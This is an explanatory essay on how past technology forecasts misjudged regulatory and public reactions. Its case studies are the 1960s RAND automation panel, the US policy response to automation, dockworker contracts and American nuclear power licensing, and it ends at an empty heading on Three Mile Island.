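# Why past technology forecasts misjudged how institutions and publics would react

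## Forecasting a reaction, and scoring the forecast

Technology forecasting means predicting what a technology will be able to do, when it will arrive and how widely people will use it. Engineers and journalists did it informally for decades. From the 1960s, research institutes and government agencies did it on a large scale, using panels of experts and long lists of dated predictions. Forecasters have made such predictions about automation, nuclear power, the internet, biotechnology and artificial intelligence. Regulators, courts, legislatures, governments and organised publics have responded to each of these technologies, sometimes trying to restrain it and sometimes trying to promote it. Here, *reaction* means both kinds of response.

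A technology forecast almost always includes a guess about how people and institutions will react. A reactor needs a licence before it can run, and a genetically modified seed needs approval before a farmer can sow it, so any forecast date for either depends on a guess about the people who grant permission. Forecasters often leave this guess unstated. When the forecast fails, the cause may be the engineering, the market or the forecaster's assumptions about how people and institutions would behave, and scoring the forecast simply as "wrong" doesn't distinguish between them. The question is therefore how often forecasters who were wrong about a technology were wrong about people and institutions, and in which direction.

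### Explicit and implicit forecasts

"Congress will pass a licensing law by 1980" is an explicit forecast of a reaction. It names a body, an act and a date, so anyone can check it in 1981. An implicit forecast is a claim about the technology that holds only if institutions behave in a certain way. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019), a review of old predictions by a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), includes a 1967 forecast that installed power in the European Economic Community would grow a hundredfold, from 3,700 megawatts in 1970 to 370,000 in 2000. The low starting figure almost certainly means that the forecasters had nuclear plants in mind. Growth of about 17% a year would require an average of about 12,000 megawatts of new plant annually, and every plant would need a site, a licence and neighbours who would accept it.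 The forecast could hold only if nobody objected or if objections never caused delays, but it stated neither condition.

One can reconstruct an implicit forecast of a reaction by asking what regulators, courts and the public would have had to do for the predicted figure to come true. This reconstruction deserves less weight than the forecaster's own words. Some growth curves were only upper limits, showing what could happen if nothing got in the way. Where the author said so, the forecast is conditional, and a reaction that breaks the condition does not refute it.

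### Four questions

A forecast of a reaction can go wrong in several ways at once, so a single mark for right or wrong throws away most of the information. Four questions recover it, for explicit and implicit forecasts alike:

1. Did the reaction come?
2. How strong was it? (How much use of the technology did it block, delay, make dearer or pay for?)
3. When did it come?
4. What form did it take: a statute, an agency's rule, a court ruling, a strike, a boycott, a subsidy?

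The *direction of the error* is whether the forecaster expected too much reaction or too little. A forecaster who expected a rule years before it came expected too much reaction by the forecast date. A mistake about the form of the reaction has no direction. Restraint and promotion need separate scores because a forecaster can expect too many subsidies and too few lawsuits for the same technology. Adding the two together would hide both errors.

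*Reaction lag* is the time from the first wide deployment of a technology, or from its first visible harm, to a binding rule or decision. The two starting points can be decades apart, so a figure for the lag means little without its starting point. In *Better anticipating unintended consequences*, Andrews describes courts as often reactive, and lawmakers and officials as often unwilling to act without evidence of harm. If that is right, counting from first harm better measures how fast institutions move, while counting from deployment measures how long the public lived with the technology before there was any rule.

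An invented case shows how the scheme works. Suppose that in 1990 a trade association forecasts that robots will spray half of a country's farmland by 2005, and that parliament will require operators to hold a licence by 1995. Robots come into wide use in 1992. In 1996 drifting spray poisons a village. Parliament debates the poisoning but passes no law. In 1999 the supreme court bars the robots from working within a kilometre of any house, which closes 30% of the farmland to them. By 2005 robots spray 35% of the farmland.

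| Question | Forecast in 1990 | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it come? | Yes | Yes | None |
| How strong? | A licence, with no land closed | 30% of farmland closed | Too little reaction expected |
| When? | 1995 | 1999 | Too much reaction expected by 1995 |
| What form? | Statute | Court ruling | Wrong body |

The reaction lag is seven years measured from deployment and three measured from the first harm. The association's growth forecast assumed that no rule would close farmland to the robots, and it was fifteen percentage points too high. On the 70% of farmland that stayed open, robots sprayed half (35 out of 70), the share the association had forecast for all farmland, so the court ruling accounts for the whole shortfall. In real cases, errors about the technology and errors about the reaction are seldom this easy to separate.

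### What the retrospective studies scored

The best-known attempt to score old technology forecasts concerns *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book in which Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed one hundred technical innovations they thought very likely before the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight judges with industrial and academic backgrounds assess the list. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) explains that the judges worked independently and rated each item on a scale from 1 to 5: "Bingo", "Okay", "Not Yet", "Oops" and "What?" (short for "What were they thinking?"). Albright averaged the ratings and counted an item as accurate if its average was 2 or lower. About 45% of the items met that standard.

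About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, compared with half or fewer in each of the other eight fields, which ranged from aerospace and defence to materials and lifestyle. Albright's explanation is that computing was already getting steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, and forecasters could follow the trend. Regulation may be another reason, since a firm in 1967 could install a computer without a licensing board's approval, whereas a drug or a reactor needed it. But broadcasting and telephones were regulated too, and Albright's scores cannot separate the two explanations, because the judges' five-point scale recorded whether an innovation had arrived, not what had held it up. For example, the four worst-rated items included two on human hibernation, which failed for biological reasons, and one on using nuclear explosives for excavation and mining, which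 raised problems of fallout and public consent as well as engineering.

The hit rate depends on the scoring rules. The futurist Andy Hines scored the same hundred items alone and found that 49% had clearly occurred by 2000, with another 25% close. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), commissioned by Open Philanthropy, scored a different set of the book's forecasts, including population and labour-force figures. When a forecast gave a single date, Mullins allowed an error of 30% of the forecast's length, or about ten years either way for a forecast running from 1967 to 2000. Twelve of 32 forecasts passed.

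Kahn and Wiener said that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates. Muehlhauser considers the charitable reading that they meant only that most items had a good chance, but rejects it because of a second list in the book. That list gives 25 "less likely" items even odds, give or take a factor of five, which means a probability of up to 83%. The hundred very likely items must then have probabilities above 83%, and since only about 45% of them were correct, Kahn and Wiener were badly overconfident. However, these forecasts were about whether technologies would arrive, so the errors don't show whether Kahn and Wiener underestimated resistance or only overestimated engineering progress.

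None of Albright's nine fields is law or politics, and Mullins's larger study has the same gap. Its 769 forecasts, from sixteen documents, fall under technology, economy, demographics, energy, environment and natural resources. Mullins also excluded causal forecasts ("because of X, Y will happen") as unverifiable, and the sample contained no negative forecasts, which predict that something will not happen before a given date. Forecasts of a reaction are very often causal, such as "after a bad accident, Congress will act", or negative, such as "nobody will stop this".

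Mullins devised a measure that suits the timing of a reaction. It is the number of years between the predicted date and the event, negative if the event came early and positive if it came late. Early and late misses roughly balanced. But an event that never happened has no date, so only 236 of the 423 forecasts in the statistical analysis entered this calculation. The average would leave out a forecast of a law that never passed, for example.

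Japan's Delphi surveys provide the nearest thing to a count of reactions. In these surveys, run since 1971, experts answer the same questions in successive rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, reports that expert panels reviewing the first five surveys found that about 70% of the topics had come true at least in part, a looser test than Albright's. For the rest, the panels recorded a reason. Technical problems were the most common, and the others included cost, rival technology, low need and "social problem". Social problems took a larger share in the first two surveys, where more of the topics had a social side. The social failures included the disposal of high-level nuclear waste, which experts had expected by 2009, and a standard for using genetically modified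 organisms in the open environment, expected by 2006. The second was an explicit forecast that an institution would act.

The "social problem" class is still loose, since it also includes a prediction that Japan would spend 1% of the cost of public buildings on their appearance. The panels explained only the failures and did not compare predicted with actual years, so they did not record a reaction that delayed a technology by fifteen years without stopping it. 未来工学研究所's *未来科学技術の実現状況調査* (2023), a follow-up by Japan's Institute for Future Engineering, reviewed 1,596 topics, mostly from later surveys, and again classed social failures separately. Again, about 70% of the topics had come true, wholly or in part.

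Forecasters' own interests help explain why so few of the items are political. The sociologist Daniel Bell complained in *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), a *Daedalus* issue on the work of a commission he chaired, that attention went to gadgets when the social arrangements for dealing with coming problems mattered more. Bell also thought the social future "relatively easy" to predict, because the problems of 1967 would still be there in 2000, but the evidence leans the other way. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared American predictions with outcomes and found that those about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than those about the technology itself. Expertise in the specific subject made no difference. "Effects" is a wider category than reactions, so this result is only suggestive. The EU Institute for Security Studies (EUISS) drew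 on a collection of failed predictions in *What we got wrong* and reached a similar view of its own field, that forecasters struggle more to anticipate how people will respond than to imagine new developments.

Political forecasts can be scored. The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts, for instance, whether the party or coalition with a majority in a country's legislature would lose, keep or strengthen that majority two elections later. The answers excluded one another and covered every outcome, so Tetlock knew that a random guesser would be right a third of the time. Muehlhauser's 2019 review treats this work as the closest to avoiding the other studies' defects. But most of the forecasts Tetlock had scored by 2005 covered no more than five years, and they dealt with matters such as elections, growth and defence budgets. Fixed answers of the same kind would suit reactions to a technology: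 no rule, a rule that slows it, or a rule that stops it.

### Hazards of looking back

People remember old forecasts selectively. Bell noticed that they forget the predicted gadgets that never appeared, while anthologies preserve the comic failures. Muehlhauser observes that writers list a few prescient hits or a few disasters, depending on whether they think long-range forecasting is feasible. The selection is worse for forecasts of reactions. Historians write about nuclear power and genetically modified crops because people fought over them, and hardly anyone writes about the public reaction to the fax machine. A collection of famous fights will therefore include many forecasters who expected too little reaction and very few who expected a fight that never came.

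Vague forecasts drop out because nobody can score them. One forecast from 1964 predicted "reliable" weather forecasts between 1972 and 1988, but nobody can say how accurate they had to be to count. Mullins could check only 57% of the forecasts that had already passed a test for clarity. Forecasts about institutions are especially likely to be too vague, since "governments will have to take an interest" is true of almost anything. The forecasts that remain tend to have a number and a unit, and forecasts about laws rarely have either.

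Some forecasts change what happens. EUISS counts several successful warnings among its failed predictions, including the computer failures expected on 1 January 2000, which technicians worked to prevent, and the loss of the ozone layer, which a ban on chlorofluorocarbons halted. A scorer who looks only at the state of the ozone layer would mark that warning wrong, even though it helped bring about the ban. A forecast can also prevent the reaction it predicts, as when a company reads that the public will be angry and changes its product, so the anger never comes. The fair way to score such forecasts is to judge their claims about what would happen if nobody acted, though the evidence for that is always indirect.

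Some technologies stall with no reaction at all. Automated grocery and department stores were among the expectations of the 1960s, and the economist John Kay remarks that they are technically feasible but that people do not want them. EUISS similarly describes the supersonic airliner Concorde as a technical marvel that failed to make the necessary profit. But regulation may also have contributed, because in 1973 the United States barred civil aircraft from flying supersonic over its land, which removed routes that might have been profitable. Attributing a shortfall to a reaction requires identifying who acted and when, and estimating how the technology would have fared otherwise, for example by looking at the farmland where the robots stayed lawful.

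## Automation in the 1960s

Most of the old forecasts that researchers have scored for accuracy don't cover laws. An exception comes from the RAND Corporation, a Californian research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force. In 1963 and 1964, two RAND forecasters asked a panel on automation what could be done about the unemployment that automation would cause, and how likely each measure was.

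In the 1960s, firms were installing computers in offices and self-regulating machinery in factories. Unemployment had been about 3% of the labour force at the end of the Korean War and had settled at a higher level after each recession since. McGee, in *Confronting Automation*, describes an "automation panic" in the press and among the public, with interest groups demanding government action but disagreeing about what it should be. According to The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020), optimists and pessimists were both certain that the change would be revolutionary. The dean of Washington Cathedral said that automation worried him more than nuclear war.

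### The RAND panel

Gordon and Helmer (1964) ran six panels for *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, war prevention and weapons. They approached about 150 people, of whom 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Forty-two of the 82 were RAND staff or consultants. By profession, 51 of the 82 were engineers, physical scientists or mathematicians, 12 were economists and nine were other social scientists. The breakdown has no category for lawyers, legislators or trade unionists.

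Each panel received four questionnaires, about two months apart, in the Delphi format that Japan's surveys later used. Helmer's *Analysis of the Future* (1967) illustrates the procedure with a question about when a machine would understand a standard IQ test and score above 150. The first answers ranged from 1975 to 2100. The organisers sent back the median and the range that held the middle half of the answers, and anyone who stayed outside that range had to give a reason. The others read these reasons and could rebut them or revise their own dates. By the fourth round the median was 1990 and the middle half ran from 1985 to 2000. Helmer noted that people without strong convictions tended to move towards the median, so a narrow range may show little more than agreement.

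The automation panel estimated dates for 25 developments. The median respondent expected the automation of office work and services to displace 25% of the "current work force" by about 1975. A quarter of the whole American labour force was about 18 million people, far more than all the country's clerical workers, so some respondents may have taken the phrase to mean only office and service workers.

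Gordon and Helmer also asked whether "revolutionary social upheavals" were likely, and what measures would soften the unemployment. Almost everyone on the panel thought unemployment would be a very serious problem. One third expected upheavals, which was about three to six people, since the panel returned between 10 and 19 questionnaires a round. The majority thought that countermeasures, taken in advance or at least afterwards, would prevent severe disruption, which assumed that governments would act.

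The panel members proposed ten countermeasures and rated each one for effectiveness, desirability and the probability that it would happen. They expressed the probabilities in words and gave no dates for the ratings. The table compares the ratings with American law in about 1985, ten years after the expected displacement.

| Measure | Desirability | Probability | US law by about 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|
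| New types of employment | High | Moderate to high | Too vague to score |
| Retraining people who lose jobs to automation | Moderate to high | High | Yes: training acts in 1962, 1973 and 1982 |
| All-out vocational training | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | Partly: more federal money from 1963 |
| Education for leisure | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | Barely: federal arts and humanities endowments in 1965 |
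| Massive aid to underdeveloped regions, at home and abroad | Moderate | Moderate | Partly: aid to Appalachia and other poor regions from 1965, but foreign aid shrank as a share of national income |
| Two years of compulsory education after high school | Moderate | Moderate | No: federal aid for voluntary study only |
| Working week shorter by 20% | Neutral to moderate | Moderate to high | No: the standard week stayed at 40 hours |
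| Massive public works, like those of the 1930s | Neutral | Moderate | Partly: about 750,000 public service jobs at the 1978 peak, ended in 1981 |
| Retirement age lower by five years | Neutral | Moderate | No: in 1983 Congress raised it from 65 to 67, in stages |
| Protecting household and service jobs from automation | Negative | Minor | No |

The panel gave its one "high" to retraining, which Congress had already agreed to fund through the Manpower Development and Training Act in March 1962, more than a year before the study began. The Vocational Education Act became law in December 1963, while the questionnaires were still circulating. In its two clearest successes, the panel had therefore forecast that Congress would continue what it was already doing.

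The panel's worst forecast was a 20% cut in the working week, from 40 hours to 32. The main union federation, the AFL-CIO, was campaigning for 35 hours, which may explain why the panel thought the cut likely without much wanting it. But in January 1964, while the study was under way, President Lyndon Johnson told Congress that he opposed even a 35-hour week because it would raise costs and share out jobs instead of creating them. The law still requires overtime pay only after 40 hours.

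The public jobs of the 1970s are harder to assess. Under laws passed in 1971 and 1973, the federal government paid local governments and charities to hire unemployed people. The Works Progress Administration, the Depression agency that the panel had in mind, employed over three million people at its peak, about 6% of the labour force. The 1970s programme peaked in 1978 at less than 1%. It was a response to recession, and automation was hardly a factor.

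Gordon and Helmer observed that the three sets of ratings were highly correlated, meaning the panel mostly thought that the measures it liked would work and would happen. Perhaps the members trusted governments to adopt good ideas, or perhaps they were hoping. Either way, there is little sign in the ratings that they thought separately about committees, budgets or opponents. Gordon and Helmer were surprised by what they called "the almost complete acceptance of the necessity of regulative legislation". Their table supports this only weakly, since the three measures it explicitly describes as legislation are among the four least desirable. They also warned that services might need protection from automation, the measure the panel liked least.

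One respondent to the survey rejected the premise, writing that the level of technology had no relation to the level of employment and that change was no faster than it had been for a century. Gordon and Helmer printed the remark in an appendix and conceded elsewhere that they should have pressed harder for the reasons behind minority opinions.

The panel also estimated when the world would respond with international agreements, paid for by automated production, that guaranteed everyone certain economic minima. The median date was 2024, which has now passed, and the middle half of answers ran from 2018 to 2100. Bauman (2020) noted in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, a look back for RAND, that a worldwide universal income had not come about, though a few nations had experimented with basic incomes.

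### A manifesto and a commission

In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), a group of more than thirty academics, writers and activists, sent President Johnson a memorandum. Its signers included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal, who agreed "though not entirely". The three revolutions were in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. The committee argued that cybernation would bring almost unlimited output with less and less labour. Since most people got their income from a job, they would lose the means to buy what the machines made.

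"The Triple Revolution", a 1964 memorandum to President Johnson, predicted that the changes it described would compel radical public measures "in the very near future and whether we like it or not". It also warned that without policies like those it proposed, the country would fall into unprecedented economic and social disorder. The signers' central demand was an adequate income for every individual and family as a matter of right. For the transition, they wanted at least $2 billion a year in public works, up to a million low-cost homes a year, and government licensing to control the speed of cybernation. They estimated that each billion dollars of public works would create 150,000 to 200,000 jobs, so $2 billion would have employed at most 400,000 of the eight million people they thought wanted jobs. Two signers, Robert Theobald and James Boggs, objected that such proposals belonged to the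 old economy of scarcity.

The White House replied within weeks, listing the war on poverty and a request to Congress for a commission on technological change. The signers had already told Johnson that such tactics would fall short, but no radical measures followed. Riots broke out in Los Angeles in 1965 and Detroit in 1967, but national unemployment was low at the time, which does not fit the memorandum's account of how unrest would arise.

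Congress was receptive to a commission, and at its 1964 hearings the Senate Subcommittee on Employment and Manpower considered a joint resolution and three bills. Johnson signed the law in August, and fourteen members began monthly meetings in January 1965. They included the sociologist Daniel Bell, the economist Robert Solow, Walter Reuther of the car workers' union and, from that summer, Thomas Watson of IBM. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books wrote that the commission's task was "to exorcise the specter of technological unemployment". That threat had largely receded before the commission reported. Conversable Economist (2014), an economics blog, puts unemployment at about 5.0% in August 1964 and 3.8% when the report came out in February 1966.

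In *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress rejected the view that surging productivity would soon make paid work obsolete. The signers of the memorandum had relied on three years of fast productivity growth, from 1961 to 1963. The commission looked at a longer period and found that output per hour in the private economy had grown by about 2% a year in the 35 years before the end of the Second World War and by 3.2% a year from 1947 to 1965, or 2.5% excluding farming. Growth had sped up, but without a sharp break, and the commission did not expect one within a decade. Studies of past inventions suggested that a major discovery took about 14 years to reach its first commercial use and perhaps five more to have a large economic effect. The commission concluded that most discoveries likely to have such an effect by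 1976 had already reached an identifiable stage of commercial development.

The commission's members attributed the number of people out of work to total demand, though machines determined which workers lost their jobs. Rising productivity reduces the hours of work needed for the same output, and each year more people look for jobs. Unemployment therefore falls only if output grows faster than productivity and the labour force combined, less any decline in the hours each person works. By the commission's figures, productivity across the whole economy was rising by 2.8% a year, the labour force would grow by 1.9%, and annual hours were falling by 0.3 to 0.4%, so output had to grow by a little over 4.3% a year to keep unemployment steady. Output grew by only 2.4% a year between 1953 and 1960, and unemployment rose. After 1960 output grew by slightly more than 4.5% a year, and unemployment fell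 from 5.6% to 4.1%.

The RAND panel did not list the government's most effective response to unemployment, which was to cut taxes so that people would spend more. Its list included training, schooling, shorter hours and public jobs. Howard Bowen, chairman of the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, credited the fall in unemployment to tax cuts and other fiscal policies from early 1964, and expected the Vietnam War to lower it further.

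The commission still recommended a programme of public service jobs, with the government as employer of last resort, and an income floor for families. Three union presidents and two other members added a comment that the problems were economically solvable but the obstacles were "essentially political", and they blamed a lack of urgency. Of the forecasts in these documents about the reaction to automation, this comment came closest to what happened.

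### The income floor in the Senate

In August 1969 President Richard Nixon proposed an income floor, though not because of automation. Under his Family Assistance Plan, the federal government would pay a family of four with no other income $1,600 a year. Families in low-paid work would also receive payments, which would shrink as their earnings rose. Nixon presented the plan as welfare reform and denied that it was a guaranteed income. It would require adults who were able to work to accept work or training.

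The House of Representatives passed the plan in April 1970 by 243 votes to 155. The Senate Finance Committee had the power to block the plan and voted it down that November. Conservatives on the committee thought the payments would discourage work, while liberals and welfare campaigners thought them far too small. The House passed a revised version in 1971, but the Senate dropped the family payments in October 1972. Congress kept an income floor for people who were old, blind or disabled. In 1975 it created a tax credit that went only to low-paid parents with earnings.

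A president, a national commission and two House majorities supported an income floor, but it did not become law. The 1964 memorandum had called for cutting the link between income and jobs. Instead, Congress tightened that link for families.

### Two errors

The panel misjudged both the technology and the law, and the first error makes the second harder to measure. Office automation displaced workers much more slowly than the median forecast implied. Between 1964 and 1975 the number of clerical workers in the United States grew by about 40%, and their share of all jobs rose. The countermeasures the panel rated were responses to mass unemployment caused by machines, so the ratings were in effect forecasts of what would happen if that unemployment occurred. Because it never did, the absence of a 32-hour week in 1975 does not show what Congress would have done if a quarter of the workforce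 had been displaced.

Unemployment later rose for reasons other than automation, reaching 9% in the recession of 1975 and 10.8% in the recession of late 1982. Congress responded to the first peak with tax cuts, longer unemployment benefits and more public jobs, and to the second mainly with a new training act. It did not shorten the workweek either time, and a few months after the second peak it voted to raise the retirement age because the pension fund was running out of money. This suggests that the panel would have overrated the chances of some of these laws even if unemployment had been high.

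In 1933, with about a quarter of workers unemployed, the Senate passed a bill for a 30-hour week. It never became law, but within five years the United States had the Works Progress Administration and a statutory limit on ordinary hours, which fell to 40 a week in 1940. A rating of "moderate to high" for a shorter week might have been reasonable if machines had displaced people on that scale.

Compulsory education after high school is the clearest overestimate, because neither the Depression nor the later recessions produced anything like it. The states set the school-leaving age, so a national rule would have needed either fifty legislatures to act or a large transfer of power to Washington. The forecast of earlier retirement was partly right, because many people did retire early, but without the law that the panel expected. Men had been able to claim a reduced pension at 62 since 1961,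 and the share of men aged 55 to 64 in the labour force fell from about 86% in 1964 to 68% in 1985.

Both errors led the panel to overestimate how much Congress would react. Its forecasts were about right for only a few measures, chiefly retraining, which was already law, and the protection of service jobs, which it correctly thought improbable.

### What the unions bargained for

Some of the measures came about through contracts instead of statutes. Helmer noticed in 1967 that unions were growing concerned about the long-term effects of automation as well as the immediate ones. Unions on the West Coast docks had acted several years earlier.

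In October 1960 the International Longshore and Warehouse Union, which represented West Coast dockers, signed a Mechanization and Modernization Agreement with the employers' Pacific Maritime Association. Container ships had begun sailing from California two years earlier. The union gave up rules on gang sizes and cargo handling that had kept more men at work than the employers wanted. In return the employers paid $29 million over five and a half years. This paid for a promise of no layoffs for fully registered dockers, a guarantee of 35 hours' pay a week if machinery reduced the work, and $7,920 on retirement at 65 after 25 years' service, with an option to leave earlier.

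This agreement amounted to a small private version of the RAND list, with an income floor added. The wage guarantee did not cover casual and partly registered dockers. Cargo traffic grew so much in the 1960s that the employers never had to pay it, so the guarantee, like the panel's laws, went untested. The peace ended when the same union struck for more than four months in 1971 and 1972, as containers were taking over the docks.

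Other unions negotiated their own terms. New York electricians won a basic week of 25 hours in 1962, though many also worked overtime. Under a 1964 contract, dockers at the port of New York accepted smaller gangs in exchange for a guaranteed 1,600 hours' pay a year. The city's newspaper printers accepted computerised typesetting in 1974 in return for jobs for life. However, fewer than a third of American workers belonged to a union, and these agreements protected people who already had the jobs. They did nothing for the teenagers and black workers whose unemployment had caused the most alarm in the 1964 memorandum.

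Dockworkers fought over automation again sixty years later. On 1 October 2024 the International Longshoremen's Association, which represents dockers on the East and Gulf Coasts, went on strike. It ended the strike three days later, accepting an offer of a 62% pay rise over six years and leaving automation for later talks. In December Donald Trump, then president-elect, publicly backed the union, saying that the harm automation did to workers far outweighed the savings. The two sides settled in January 2025, and the members ratified the contract in February. It bans fully automated equipment and ties jobs to new semi-automated machinery. The East Coast dockers had used a strike threat to keep restrictions on machines that the West Coast dockers gave up in 1960 in return for a share of the gains. Private contracts set the rules in both disputes. The current one runs until September 2030, and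 Congress has passed no law on port automation.

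## Nuclear power in the United States

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required a federal licence for every nuclear power plant in the United States, so forecasts of the industry's growth depended partly on assumptions about how officials and their challengers would behave. RAND's automation panel had expected Congress to do more than it did. The nuclear forecasters made the opposite mistake and expected officials, courts and neighbours not to interfere. They also greatly overestimated growth in electricity demand, which was probably the larger error.

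### The forecasts

The country's first central nuclear power station, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, reached full power in December 1957. Utilities began ordering plants in large numbers in the mid-1960s, after General Electric and Westinghouse offered to build them at fixed prices. Gielecki and Hewlett, in *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States*, report that the manufacturers ran up large unexpected costs on these contracts, but the offers made reactors look like an ordinary commercial product. From 1965 to 1973 utilities ordered an average of 23 reactors a year.

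In December 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission, the federal agency responsible for nuclear energy, published *Nuclear power 1973-2000* (1972), which forecast between 825 and 1,500 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000. A gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts, roughly the output of one large reactor. The country had 98 gigawatts in 2000, so even the low end of the forecast was more than eight times the actual figure. That low end was also slightly more than the total capacity of all American power stations in 2000, which was about 810 gigawatts. Marvel and May, in *Game Changers for Nuclear Energy*, cite another official projection of 1,200 gigawatts, with almost 700 to be added during the 1990s. Nuclear capacity fell slightly in that decade as utilities closed old reactors.

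Forecasts over shorter periods were also too high. *Nuclear Power Choices and the Future* (McPeak, 1981), a doctoral thesis, collected thirteen forecasts published between 1964 and 1975 by government bodies, trade journals and others. On average they put nuclear capacity in 1980 at 119 gigawatts, but at the start of that year it was about 55. The average depends partly on McPeak's conversions and adjustments to several of the forecasts. For example, the Federal Power Commission's 1964 forecast was 70 gigawatts, which McPeak adjusted to 92. The Commission had assumed that reactors would produce 85% of their maximum output over a year, but in 1979 they produced 53%.

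| Forecaster and date | Year forecast | Gigawatts forecast | Gigawatts running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Power Commission, 1964 | 1980 | 70 | 55 |
| Bureau of Mines, 1968 | 1980 | 70 to 110 | 55 |
| Atomic Energy Commission, 1972 (two forecasts) | 1980 | 127 to 166 | 55 |
| Department of the Interior, 1975 | 1980 | 93 | 55 |
| Atomic Energy Commission, 1972 | 2000 | 825 to 1,500 | 98 |

The oldest forecast in the table was the closest. The later ones tracked reactor orders, which were a misleading guide to future capacity. At the end of 1972, utilities had about 145 gigawatts of reactors built or on order. The AEC's two middle estimates for 1980 were 132 and 151 gigawatts, so the agency came close to assuming that all those reactors would be running within eight years. Its sample schedule allowed the same eight years between signing a contract and selling power, so the estimates left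 no room for lawsuits, redesigns or utilities running out of money.

The low forecast for 2000 needed still more cooperation. Growing from about 15 gigawatts in 1972 to 825 in 2000 meant adding 29 gigawatts a year for 28 years, with two federal permissions for every reactor. Davis (2019), in *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*, a history for the American Nuclear Society, calls 1974 remarkable because the AEC issued 13 operating licences in ten months, for about 10 gigawatts. The forecast required more than twice that pace every year. In 1974 the AEC hoped that standard designs and sites approved in advance would cut its eight-year schedule to less than six, but this explicit forecast of how institutions would behave was wrong.

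### A promoter that issued the licences

Forecasters had some reason to expect little resistance, because for years very few people were in a position to obstruct nuclear power. *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992), the regulator's official history of the years from 1963 to 1971, describes how concentrated authority was. The 1954 act told the AEC both to encourage nuclear power and to protect the public from it. Walker calls the agency "at once a promoter, a subsidizer, a supplier, a publicist", as well as an inspector and an enforcer. It gave regulation much less attention and money than weapons and promotion. In Congress, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy alone handled every bill on nuclear power, and both chambers usually accepted its advice.

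The government also took over much of the risk. In 1957 Congress limited what the industry would have to pay after a serious accident. State commissions, which set electricity prices, let utilities charge customers for the cost of new plants. AIER's *Nuclear Power* (2026), a paper from a free-market research institute, describes this as, in effect, insurance for utilities that adopted an experimental technology. On this view, the forecasts depended on government promotion from the start.

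The Atomic Energy Commission both forecast the growth of nuclear power and licensed nuclear plants, and its leaders wanted the forecast to come true. In a 1971 book he co-wrote, its chairman, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, predicted that nuclear power would be so cheap and abundant that it would transform poor countries.

There had been early signs that the public might object. In 1962 New York's electricity company, Consolidated Edison, proposed a reactor in Queens, across the river from Manhattan, but it withdrew the plan in 1964 after residents and city politicians protested. Later in 1964 a Californian utility dropped plans for a reactor at Bodega Bay, close to the San Andreas fault, after the AEC's own staff doubted that the site was safe. Walker finds that the public overwhelmingly accepted nuclear power in the early 1960s but was growing sceptical by the end of the decade, first over heated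 water from the plants and then over radiation and accidents.

### Courts and hearing rooms

The National Environmental Policy Act, which became law on 1 January 1970, required every federal agency to study the environmental effects of its major decisions and to consider alternatives. The AEC's rules kept this new duty small. Its licensing boards did not have to consider environmental questions unless someone raised them, and they could not consider most such questions in cases already under way. The boards would accept other agencies' certificates on water pollution. The AEC would not consider changes to plants under construction until their owners applied for operating licenses.

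Opponents of a plant at Calvert Cliffs, on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland, sued. In July 1971 the federal appeals court in Washington struck down all four rules and ordered the AEC to weigh each plant's environmental harm against its benefits. The decision came thirteen and a half years after Shippingport reached full power. The AEC did not appeal. It rewrote its procedures, prepared new environmental studies for dozens of reactors, and issued very few licences for more than a year. The Calvert Cliffs plant opened in 1975.

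The ruling strengthened an existing veto point in the licensing process. A utility needed a construction permit, which required a public hearing, and later an operating licence, for which a hearing was possible but not mandatory. Opponents could take part as "intervenors", with lawyers and the right to question witnesses. The licensing boards rarely refused a plant, but each disputed issue took time, and after 1971 the issues included whether the electricity was needed.

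State governments intervened too. *Uranium Triangle* (2022), a study of reactor licensing, finds that from the 1970s more liberal states were more likely to do so. It also links heavier state involvement to longer waits for a licence, and longer waits to fewer minor safety incidents once a reactor was running. The second link suggests that some of the delay improved safety, though the utilities that took longer may also have been more careful.

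The AEC published its forecast of 825 to 1,500 gigawatts seventeen months after a court stopped the licensing process with its Calvert Cliffs ruling. By then utilities had also begun to cancel reactors. The Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983) lists seven cancellations in 1972, six of which involved objections to the site. Citizens opposed one reactor because it would heat Cayuga Lake in New York, and environmentalists fought two that would draw cooling water from the Hudson. Federal regulators found the two sites for the other three reactors unsuitable because one had geological problems and the other, meant for two reactors, had too many people and some hazardous materials nearby.

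### Rules that changed during construction

A utility could get a construction permit with an unfinished design and complete the drawings during construction. Regulators changed the rules often in the 1970s, and if they issued a new safety standard during construction, the builder might have to redesign pipes or cables it had already installed. Workers stood idle while engineers revised the plans, and the utility kept paying interest.

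Some of the changes responded to public pressure, but others corrected problems that engineers had not foreseen as they moved quickly to much larger reactors. In March 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the insulation around some cables. The fire disabled several of the reactor's safety systems. Regulators then wrote stricter fire rules for plants across the country. Those rules were a reaction in this report's sense, but they also corrected a design error, so a scorer who puts the whole cost under "regulation" treats an engineering mistake as a political one.

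In 1974 Congress ended the AEC's double role by abolishing the agency and giving licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and promotion to a separate research administration. According to ORNL, the national laboratory at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, the AEC's low forecast for 2000 was 850 gigawatts in 1974, and its successor cut that to 625 a year later.

### State votes and Three Mile Island

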